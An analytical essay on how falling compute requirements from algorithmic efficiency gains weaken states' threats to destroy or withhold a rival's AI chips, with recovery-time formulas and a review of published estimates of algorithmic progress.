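# How algorithmic efficiency gains erode deterrence by denial of compute

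## What is deterrence by denial of compute?

Deterrence by denial of compute is one state's attempt to discourage a rival's advanced AI project by threatening to take away the computing power the project needs. Suppose that in September 2024 a state had threatened to destroy a rival's largest training cluster, a site the size of Colossus 1, then the largest AI data center in the world. Colossus 1 held the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. A rival that lost such a site could not have trained a leading model until it rebuilt. Now suppose that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for that model to a tenth within two years. (The tenfold figure is illustrative; estimates of the real rate vary considerably.) By September 2026 the rival would need only 10,000 such chips to train it. It might gather them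 from whatever survived a strike, or install them in a building that nobody is watching, so the same threat would deter it much less.

The Royal Australian Navy (2025) traces the term "deterrence by denial" to the scholar Glenn Snyder, who defined it in 1960. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on denial strategies, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, in which a state threatens harm far greater than anything the aggressor stands to gain, from deterrence by denial, in which it sets out to frustrate the attack itself. In the case of AI, threatening to wreck a rival's ports if it builds a dangerous system is punishment, while threatening to stop it from building the system is denial. A threat of denial is only as strong as the rival's expectation of failure. Leaders may give up if they expect a strike to delay them by four years, but they probably won't if they expect a delay of four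 months. Falling compute requirements weaken denial but leave punishment more or less unchanged, because punishment does not depend on how many chips a model needs.

### Compute and its uses

"Compute" means both the chips that build and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

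In a training run, a developer uses thousands of chips for weeks or months to feed a model an enormous amount of data and adjust the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. These numbers are called the model's weights, and they are stored as a file once the run ends.

AI developers use their chips to train models, to run experiments that show which ideas deserve a full training run, and to serve users, which specialists call inference. The final training run takes a small share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final runs of the models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share at about 12% and 23%. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend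 to leave chips idle more of the time, so final runs may account for a larger share of the actual calculation. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

A state that destroyed a developer's main clusters would stop its experiments as well as its training runs, so the damage would go well beyond one unfinished model. But a developer can skip many experiments if it already knows which ones worked, either because a competitor published them or because its own staff remember. Denain and Wu expect such a follower to replicate results at a fraction of the original cost, but their data on whether followers spend less on experiments are inconclusive, since MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does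 not.

### Why compute looks like a good target

An AI project also needs researchers, data, algorithms and usually the weights of earlier models. A rival can steal most of these, but stealing a file doesn't deprive its owner of it. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, track them and stop them at a border. It can't do the same with ideas or weights, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been published. This difference underlies much of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI.

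A small example came in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that Amazon concluded in September that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, but most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups.

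Large clusters are also expensive. Epoch AI (2025) put the typical cost of an AI data center at $29 billion per gigawatt of power capacity, and Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expected the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. Large clusters are hard to hide, too. Epoch AI maintains a public database of the largest sites, compiled from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes one of these sites, a 1,200-acre campus in Shackelford County, Texas, designed to draw 2 gigawatts and hold 4.2 million H100-equivalents. Satellite images show workers' progress on the roof of the first building. If a research institute can see this much with commercial imagery, an intelligence agency can presumably see more. But Epoch AI warns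 that data centers drawing less than 100 megawatts are harder to find, and that together they may account for a good deal of power.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, some 15% of all the compute that chipmakers had delivered. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that by July 2026 a little over 60 sites worldwide, some still under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, who teach at the US Naval War College, conclude in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* that the new "megacampuses" concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few fixed places. That seems right, but the same figures imply that nearly three quarters of the world's AI compute is in smaller or more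 ordinary sites, so an attacker who destroyed every giant campus would leave most of the chips intact. The case for compute as a target therefore also assumes that a leading model needs a giant campus.

The last attraction is that data centers are slow to replace. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. These figures are for companies building in peacetime with money, grid connections and a supplier willing to sell them chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) calls training clusters "costly and slow to reconstitute" and lists as bottlenecks grid connections that can take years,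 scarce electrical equipment and shortages of skilled labor.

### Destroying clusters and withholding chips

A state can deny a rival compute by destroying its existing clusters or by refusing to sell it chips for new ones. Destroying clusters removes compute immediately and, if done with missiles, is an act of war. Refusing to sell chips is ordinary trade policy, which the United States already practices, but it only slows the growth of a rival's compute and takes years to have a significant effect. In written testimony to a U.S. House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese AI companies as short of compute both because of American export controls and because they have less capital. He compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

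A supplier that has already withheld chips from its rival has little left to threaten, so export controls work less as a warning than as a standing handicap. They do make destruction more lasting. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centers that housed the three supercomputers of Yandex, the Russian internet company. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, an older American-designed chip that Russia will not easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The episode is not a test of AI deterrence, because Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centers and Russia is years behind the leading AI powers. It does show withholding and destruction working together, since the drones removed chips that the embargo makes hard to replace.

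Efficiency gains weaken both forms of denial. If bombing or a refusal to sell leaves a rival with a tenth of the chips it wanted, a tenfold fall in the compute required lets it reach the same capability with the chips it has.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for this kind of deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put forward in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. They argue that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be able to dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. In their view, rivals will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance to prevent either outcome, and a government that understands this will hesitate to start one. They think this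 is already the default situation among the AI powers, with or without a treaty.

They arrange the possible actions on a ladder of escalation. Only some of the rungs involve taking compute away.

| Rung | What it involves | Effect on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learning what a rival's project is doing | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | Some loss or waste |
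| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupting data centers or their power supply, deleting code | Loss until repaired |
| Physical attack | Striking data centers or power plants | Loss until rebuilt |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, or threatening assets unrelated to AI | Large loss, shading into punishment |

Hendrycks and colleagues consider physical attacks "likely unnecessary" because the lower rungs of the escalation ladder should be enough. The top rung, which includes threats to non-AI assets, mixes denial with punishment, because such threats would work just as well against a project that needed hardly any chips.

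The scheme depends on the claim that AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect. According to the proposal, no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and burying one is a poor remedy. Construction could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could strike during construction. Brookings also doubts fortification, since reinforced buildings and air defenses are available but costly and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

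Much of this reasoning depends on size, though. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the difficulty of cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground, but they grant that smaller underground installations are much easier. If a dangerous model came to need only a small installation, the argument against burying it would be much weaker. In a passage on inspections, they briefly consider a "far future" in which AI development "requires less centralization or requires fewer computational resources", and suggest that AI inspectors might then verify what a project is doing without revealing its secrets. They also do not mean the standoff to last for decades, so how much erosion matters depends partly on how long the deterrent has to last.

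MAIM has drawn much criticism, but governments and their advisers are taking the underlying idea seriously. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented the report to a wider public as a call to consider bombing Chinese data centers, which is much blunter than the recommendation.

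### The erosion thesis

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategic options and open research questions, a threat of sabotage requires red lines that the deterring state can monitor, a credible ability to carry out the sabotage, and the will to do it. The survey also raises the question of whether a state could sabotage a project repeatedly. Falling compute requirements affect a state's ability to monitor red lines, to carry out sabotage, and to repeat it.

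*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that generally favors deterrence and cooperation over racing, argues that progress in algorithms and hardware does not depend on big clusters in particular places. It warns that once enough of this progress accumulates, along with better methods for training across scattered sites, developers will no longer need big data centers even to push beyond the current frontier. This argument groups algorithmic efficiency with better chips and distributed training. The three reinforce one another, but only algorithmic efficiency helps a state that can't buy new chips.

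The erosion thesis combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that efficiency gains speed up recovery. After a strike or an embargo, a project has to rebuild until it has enough compute to reach its target capability. If the amount it needs keeps shrinking in the meantime, the project is delayed less than the number of destroyed chips would suggest. This holds only if efficiency keeps improving after the clusters are gone and the improvements reach the state that lost them. It also assumes that the target capability is fixed. A rival that wants to be ahead of everyone else has a target that keeps rising, and the record for the largest data center has been doubling every seven months.

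The other claim is that projects get easier to hide, which matters before any strike because a state can only threaten what it can find. At the ratio of power to computing planned for the Texas campus, the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the opening example would draw a little under 50 megawatts, already below the level at which Epoch AI finds sites harder to spot. A tenfold efficiency gain would cut that to about 5 megawatts, though an embargoed state might have to use older chips that draw more power. For this claim to hold, the compute needed for a dangerous capability has to fall below the amount a state can hide before rivals get better at finding it. If both claims are right, an attacker would have to strike more often to cause the same delay, and its targets would be increasingly hard to locate.

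## How do falling compute requirements shorten the delay?

The same calculation explains both faster recovery and easier hiding. A project with too few chips for the model it wants can get more chips or wait until the model needs fewer. In practice it does both at once, so the wait depends on how fast it adds chips and how fast the model's compute requirements fall.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date, as Epoch AI also defines it in an explainer on AI software progress. Suppose a capability now takes a third of the compute it took in January 2025. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP today then achieves what would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with January 2025 methods, so its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

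According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulating AI by the size of training runs, effective compute is always relative to a chosen measure of performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is also harder to measure than plain training compute. The same improvements might multiply effective compute by 3 on one test and by 10 on another.

To keep the algebra simple, let every training run last the same number of weeks, so that the number of chips can stand for the compute in a run. Let a project's hardware grow at a continuous annual rate *h* and its efficiency at a rate *s*. If it starts with effective compute *E*₀, then after *t* years it has

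$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{(h+s)t}$$

Continuous rates are convenient because they can be added together. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so growth of 2.5× a year is a rate of about 0.92, 3× is 1.10, and 10× is 2.30.

### Losing 90% of the hardware

Now an attacker destroys a fraction *f* of the hardware. The efficiency gains survive, since they consist of code, data and what the staff know. The project restarts with (1 − *f*)*E*₀ of effective compute. If hardware and efficiency go on growing at their old percentage rates, it is back at *E*₀ after a time *T*, where

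$$(1-f)\,e^{(h+s)T} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-f}}{h+s}$$

The setback, *T*, is the same for every later capability, because the project follows its old path *T* years late. The formula also applies to withheld chips if *f* is the share of the project's intended hardware that it can't get.

Take *f* = 0.9, so that the top of the fraction is ln 10, or 2.30, and let hardware grow 2.5× a year. With no efficiency gains the setback is 2.30 / 0.92 = 2.5 years, or about 30 months. If efficiency also triples every year, it falls to 2.30 / (0.92 + 1.10), about 14 months. At 10× a year it is about 9 months. (The 3× figure is at the low end of the central estimates that Epoch AI has collected, and 10× is the best guess of the explainer's author.)

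In the 10× case, the project regains its old level with only 19% of its old hardware. Its surviving stock of chips has nearly doubled, and a fivefold efficiency gain makes up for the hardware it still lacks.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the factor by which an attack cuts the project's hardware, so destroying 99% of it instead of 90% only doubles the delay. If the project's efficiency triples every year, an attacker would have to destroy 99.4% of its hardware to restore the original 30-month delay. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the figure is 99.97%, and no plausible campaign would achieve either level of destruction.

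An attacker would have to destroy 90% of a project's hardware every 14 months to stop it from ever passing its old level if efficiency improves 3× a year, or every 9 months at 10×. Each strike is also harder than the last because efficiency gains carry over, so the attacker has to leave less hardware each time. At 3× a year, the first strike leaves 10% of the original stock, the second about 3%, and the third less than 1%. By then the targets are small sites, which are the hardest to find.

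### How fast hardware grows

The rate of 2.5× a year comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. It measures growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The formula requires the growth rate of the installed stock, meaning all chips in use, so the sales figure is only a proxy.

If chip sales grow by a steady percentage each year and few chips are retired, it is reasonable to assume that the stock eventually grows by the same percentage, because recent sales always make up most of it. When sales grow 2.5× a year, the last two years account for 84% of all chips ever sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* likewise describes the last two years of shipments as a large majority of the total.

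But sales have not grown steadily. Epoch AI estimates that they grew roughly 6× in 2023 before growth settled at about 2.5× a year, and it sees some sign of a further slowdown that is not statistically significant. After such a surge, the stock can grow faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI's own compute grew faster, at about 4× a year, because a single company can also increase its share of the total. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the world stock would grow more slowly, at 2.25× a year.

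The choice of *h* matters less when efficiency improves quickly, because efficiency then accounts for most of the recovery. Raising *h* from 2.25× to 4× a year cuts the setback from 34 months to 20 if efficiency doesn't improve, but only from 9 months to between 7 and 8 if efficiency improves 10× a year. A state under embargo may have a much lower *h* than these rates, which would make its recovery depend even more on efficiency.

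### If chip production stops too

An attacker might try to stop hardware growth altogether by destroying chip production along with the clusters. This is at least conceivable because, as *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out, a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. The paper examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they later decide to, and it counts the concentration of chip production as an asset worth preserving.

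With *h* at zero after the strike, the project has to get back to its old level on efficiency alone:

$$T = \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-f}}{s}$$

For *f* = 0.9, that takes about 25 months if efficiency improves 3× a year and 12 months if it improves 10× a year. Without efficiency gains it would never happen, so here they turn permanent denial into a delay rather than just shortening a delay.

The setback is also no longer the same for every capability. Without the strike, the project would have had growing hardware as well, so it falls further behind its old schedule as time passes. Consider a capability that it would have reached *T*₀ years after the strike date. Reaching it on efficiency alone takes (ln(1/(1 − *f*)) + (*h* + *s*)*T*₀) / *s* years, where *h* is the old hardware rate. Subtracting *T*₀ gives a setback of

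$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-f}}{s} + \frac{h}{s}\,T_0$$

Every year of distance to the target therefore adds *h*/*s* years of delay, which is 10 months at 3× and just under 5 months at 10×. The table shows the setback in months after losing 90% of the hardware.

| Efficiency gain per year | Hardware keeps growing 2.5× a year | Hardware stops: return to the pre-strike level | Hardware stops: capability due one year after the strike |
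|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Never | Never |
| 3× | 14 | 25 | 35 |
| 10× | 9 | 12 | 17 |

Stopping chip production roughly doubles the delay if compute requirements fall 3× a year and adds less if they fall 10×, at least for capabilities that were close. It is most effective against distant capabilities, so an attacker gains more by stopping production early, when the evidence of danger is probably weakest. These figures don't account for chips wearing out. Epoch AI can ignore retired chips in its totals because new sales far outnumber them, but without new sales every failed chip would be a lasting loss. Since AI chips generally last several years, failures would affect the 35-month figure more than the 12-month one.

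### How long until a training run fits hidden hardware

The hiding claim needs no strike. Let *R* be the number of chips that a training run for some dangerous capability requires today, and let *H* be the rival's hidden capacity, the number it could use without anyone finding them. The requirement shrinks at the rate *s*, so it falls to *H* when *R*e^(−*st*) = *H*, which gives

$$t = \frac{\ln(R/H)}{s}$$

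As an illustration, if *R* is 100,000 chips, the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024, and *H* is 1,000, the gap is a factor of 100. Efficiency gains close it in about 50 months at 3× a year and 24 months at 10×. Barnett suggests that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. If *R* is 10,000, the waiting times halve to about 25 and 12 months.

A capability that nobody has reached yet probably needs more compute than today's largest training runs use. If it needed 10 million chips with current methods, efficiency gains would reduce that to 1,000 in about 100 months at 3× a year and 48 months at 10×. Barnett gives the example that governing AI through compute becomes infeasible when someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. If that model needed 100,000 chips today, this point would be roughly ten years away at 3× and five at 10× by the same formula,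 although nobody knows whether efficiency could improve by a factor of 100,000 without hitting some limit.

If the rival also doubled its hidden stock of chips every year, the delay would fall from 50 months to 31 at 3× and from 24 months to 18 at 10×. The rival could also train for longer. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips, which brings the date forward by about 8 months at 3× and 4 months at 10×. An intelligence agency that halved the number of chips a rival could hide would push the date back by the same amounts, but it would have to halve the number again to gain that much time again.

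Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of, say, 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. *H* would then be the total across all the sites that rivals have missed, not just the size of the largest.

### What could break these results

These estimates assume that a strike would not change *s*. But researchers find efficiency gains partly by running experiments, and a strike would take away most of the chips they use for them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, but even a moderate slowdown would lengthen the setback substantially. If the strike halved *s*, requirements would fall 1.7× a year instead of 3×. The setback would then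 rise from 14 months to 19 if hardware kept growing, and from 25 months to 50 if production stopped.

Using a single value of *s* for all capabilities is a bigger simplification. Some improvements save more compute in larger runs, and a project that has lost its clusters can only do smaller ones. If a run ten times larger gets twice the efficiency gain, losing 90% of the chips cuts effective compute by a factor of 20. With production stopped, returning to the old level then takes 33 months at 3× a year instead of 25.

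Compute requirements may also fall at different rates for copying a capability and for reaching it first. Copying is often easier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, which saves a great deal of compute. But as Epoch AI notes, distillation doesn't let a developer exceed the larger model's capability. It would therefore be of little help to a rival trying to build the first dangerous system.

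*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), however, suggests that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. In its example, scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to match the later Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo used. Data on how little compute later systems needed to match AlphaGo don't include gains of that kind. It is therefore unclear whether a rate measured on existing models is too high or too low for a new one.

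The level of capability that the deterring state wants to delay may rise over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes the compute needed for a particular level of capability, which falls over time, from the compute needed for a frontier model, which rises. If the deterring state mainly fears that its rival will get ahead, the ratio between the two sides' effective compute matters more than the date the rival reaches a given capability. A strike that destroys 90% of the rival's hardware leaves it with a tenth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. If both sides' hardware and efficiency keep growing at the same rates, that ratio stays the same, however fast efficiency improves. Efficiency gains therefore shorten the delay to a given capability, but do not by themselves restore the rival's position relative to the deterring state.

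The formulas also treat chips as interchangeable. Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications, and real performance can differ. Scattered, older or poorly connected chips may be much less useful for training than the same nominal compute in one modern cluster. Destroying the best-connected 50% of a rival's chips may therefore do more than 50% of the possible damage. The delay also depends on how the project uses its chips. If final training runs use as small a share of total compute as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, a company that kept a tenth of its chips could, in principle, still complete its next final run on time by giving up all other uses of them, including the experiments that keep *s* high.

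Last, the formula assumes that the defender keeps building. If it gives up, or if investors refuse to pay for buildings that may be bombed, the setback will be much longer than calculated. But the formula can also overstate the setback, because it treats hardware growth as a percentage of what survived. A project that loses 90% of its chips therefore also receives only a tenth of its planned deliveries. If the factories are intact and chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the project makes up its losses in about 8 months with no efficiency gains, 5 months at 3× and 4 months at 10×.

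Some of those chips already exist on the day of the strike. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The rest had not yet been installed. They would need buildings with power and cooling, and the largest sites take about two years to build. A defender with half-finished sites or spare space could come close to the 4-to-8-month figures, while one starting from empty land would take longer.

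## How fast are compute requirements falling?

Researchers inferred the rates of 3× and 10× a year from the training compute, test scores and release dates of existing models. Nobody has measured efficiency gains directly at the scale of a leading model. A direct test would mean spending a modern training budget on an obsolete method, which companies have little reason to do.

### Two ways of measuring

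In the simpler method, a researcher picks a fixed level of performance and finds the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a graph of compute (on a logarithmic scale) against release date, these record-setting models form a falling line whose slope is the rate. If the record drops from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the requirement has fallen 10×. Epoch AI calls this approach "lines on a graph" in its explainer on software progress. The method requires very few assumptions, but each line usually runs through only a handful of models.

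The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. Researchers estimate how much better models should have become from extra compute alone, and credit the rest of the improvement to efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra labor and capital can't explain. In a simple version, a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F*:

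$$C = k\ln F + b$$

Here *k* is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, by a factor of

$$e^{\Delta b/k}$$

This approach uses more of the data, but a small error in *k* changes the answer greatly. If *k* is too low, the equation underestimates the effect of compute and counts improvements from bigger training runs as efficiency gains. It also assumes that the efficiency gain is the same for small and large runs, which is probably false.

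### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain available to a developer pursuing a capability that nobody has reached. A state rebuilding after a strike can expect the catch-up rate if another country already has the capability it wants, but only the frontier rate if it is trying to reach that capability first.

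Catch-up is probably faster than frontier progress. A follower can distill the leader's model, knows that the goal is attainable, and often learns something about the leader's methods. Catch-up is also easier to measure, because the models trained with less compute actually exist. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Researchers usually extrapolate from a model family, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same methods and data.

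Lines on a graph can only measure catch-up, because each starts with a model that has already reached the capability level it tracks. Equations come closer to measuring frontier progress, especially when researchers include only the best models of their time and exclude distilled ones.

### Estimates of frontier progress

The compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance has historically fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed 231 models, using evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection. Their equation starts from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as it gets more parameters and data, and treats each year of progress as if it multiplied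 both. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the version they chose, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Compute requirements are falling by an estimated 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation used for the estimate barely changes the central figure but widens the interval to 1.6× to 256×, so much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of equation. The study behind this estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later tuning that makes a model follow instructions or reason through problems. The estimate is also an average for the whole field, so it measures frontier progress only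 if leading developers improved at the same pace as everyone else.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a newer study by some of the same researchers, has a higher central estimate. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, ten times more compute raised capability by about 0.39 units on average. Among the most capable models, excluding those known to be distilled, better methods and data added about 0.30 units a year at constant compute. A year of progress therefore raised capability about as much as a sixfold increase in compute (10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6).

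The estimated rate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to estimate *k*. The first two give 5× and 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The confidence intervals for the three run from 1× to 50×. Estimating *k* from all models with known compute lowers the rate to 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×), but this is probably too low, because later models had better methods as well as more compute, and the calculation attributes the gains from both to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20× (7× to 40×), but compute and methods improved together, so a regression has difficulty separating their effects. Estimates from the same dataset therefore range from about 3× to 20×, depending on how the researcher separates the effect of compute from that of better methods.

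Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure closer to practical work. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, tracks how long a software task can be, in human working time, for an agent to complete it in half of its attempts. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3× a year. From the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, they estimated that ten times more compute makes the tasks about 2.8 times longer, which implies that effective compute grew about 14× a year. Actual training compute grew about 4×, which leaves 3.5× for efficiency. The 95% interval runs from about 2× to 37×. The estimate includes gains from post-training, but its most important step, the link between compute and task length, relies on just two model families.

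Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated progress shared across the field from the advantages of particular companies. They compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, or roughly 3.5× a year. The annual figure is uncertain, though, because in their regression the whole gain already appears among models from late 2023 to mid-2024, with no further gain after that. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute, which suggests that a developer trying to push the frontier can't rely on efficiency alone.

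### Estimates of catch-up progress

The highest estimates appear in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen score thresholds, he estimated how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell. The median estimate was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the thresholds he trusted most was 57× a year, rounded to 60× in the title.

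The individual lines range from 2× a year at one threshold to 30,000× at another. Extreme values pull the average up but hardly affect the median, so the median is the better summary. When Scher removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have used compute wastefully, the average dropped from 57× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. His overall guess, which also accounts for earlier studies, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. For one capability level, Scher predicted a 20× fall over the following year, and a critic who thought his method unreliable still predicted about 13×.

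Other measurements of catch-up also tend to be higher than 3× a year. As a check on their main result, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate separately for ten narrow bands of capability and found a median of about 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15% fell 50-fold during their sample, or nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If those falls took about two years, the annual rates were about 7× and 90×.

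Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and put the rate at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He intends the guess to cover all training, including post-training, and presents it as one he might revise on another day.

| Estimate | Models | Method | Gain per year | Interval | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
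| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Equation | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× (95%) | Frontier |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main approach | Mostly 2023–2025 | Equation | 6× | 1×–50× (95%, across families) | Frontier |
| Same, regression | Same | Equation | 20× | 7×–40× (95%) | Frontier |
| Same, direct check | Same | Lines | 10× (median) | 2×–400× (full range) | Catch-up |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Equation | 3.5× | 2×–37× (95%) | Frontier |
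| MIRI, median and weighted mean | 2023–2025 | Lines | 16× and 57× | 2×–30,000× (full range) | Catch-up |
| MIRI, overall guess | – | Judgment | 20× | 2×–200× (80%) | Catch-up |
| Epoch AI, best guess | – | Judgment | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) | Both |

Most central estimates fall between 3× and 6× for frontier progress and between 10× and 20× for catch-up. Their uncertainty intervals overlap so much that differences in method could explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is in the expected direction, and it makes sense to use a lower rate for a capability that nobody has reached.

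Papers published since mid-2026 still use these figures. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of training efficiency in late November. In June, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) used 3× as a cautious value and also cited the 6× estimate. Barnett gave a range of 3× to 60× in August. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) used the 2024 baseline and a similar rate for image recognition, where compute requirements halve every nine months. It also used a figure of 9% a year, which counts only the gains that don't depend on the size of the training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an earlier survey, cites only the 2024 study and gives 2× to 6×. The choice of figure matters for policy. If a project loses 90% of its chips and its remaining hardware then grows 2.5× a year, the setback lasts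 14 months at 3× but under 6 months at 60×.

### Where the estimates could go wrong

These estimates are less independent than they appear. Ho argues in Epoch AI's explainer that several approaches are unlikely to all point to rapid progress by coincidence. But the 2025 studies all draw on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and two of them take a crucial slope from the same Llama 3.1 models. An error in the shared data would affect every study that uses it.

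Such errors are likely because developers of leading proprietary models rarely publish their training compute. For the largest of these models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outside website's estimates, although their main results held up without them. The Rosetta Stone paper's main approach gets *k* from just 12 Llama models. Lines drawn through the models with the lowest recorded compute are especially vulnerable to these errors, because those models are the most likely to have an entry that is too low. An early version of Scher's analysis produced a rate of about 200× a year, largely because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models.

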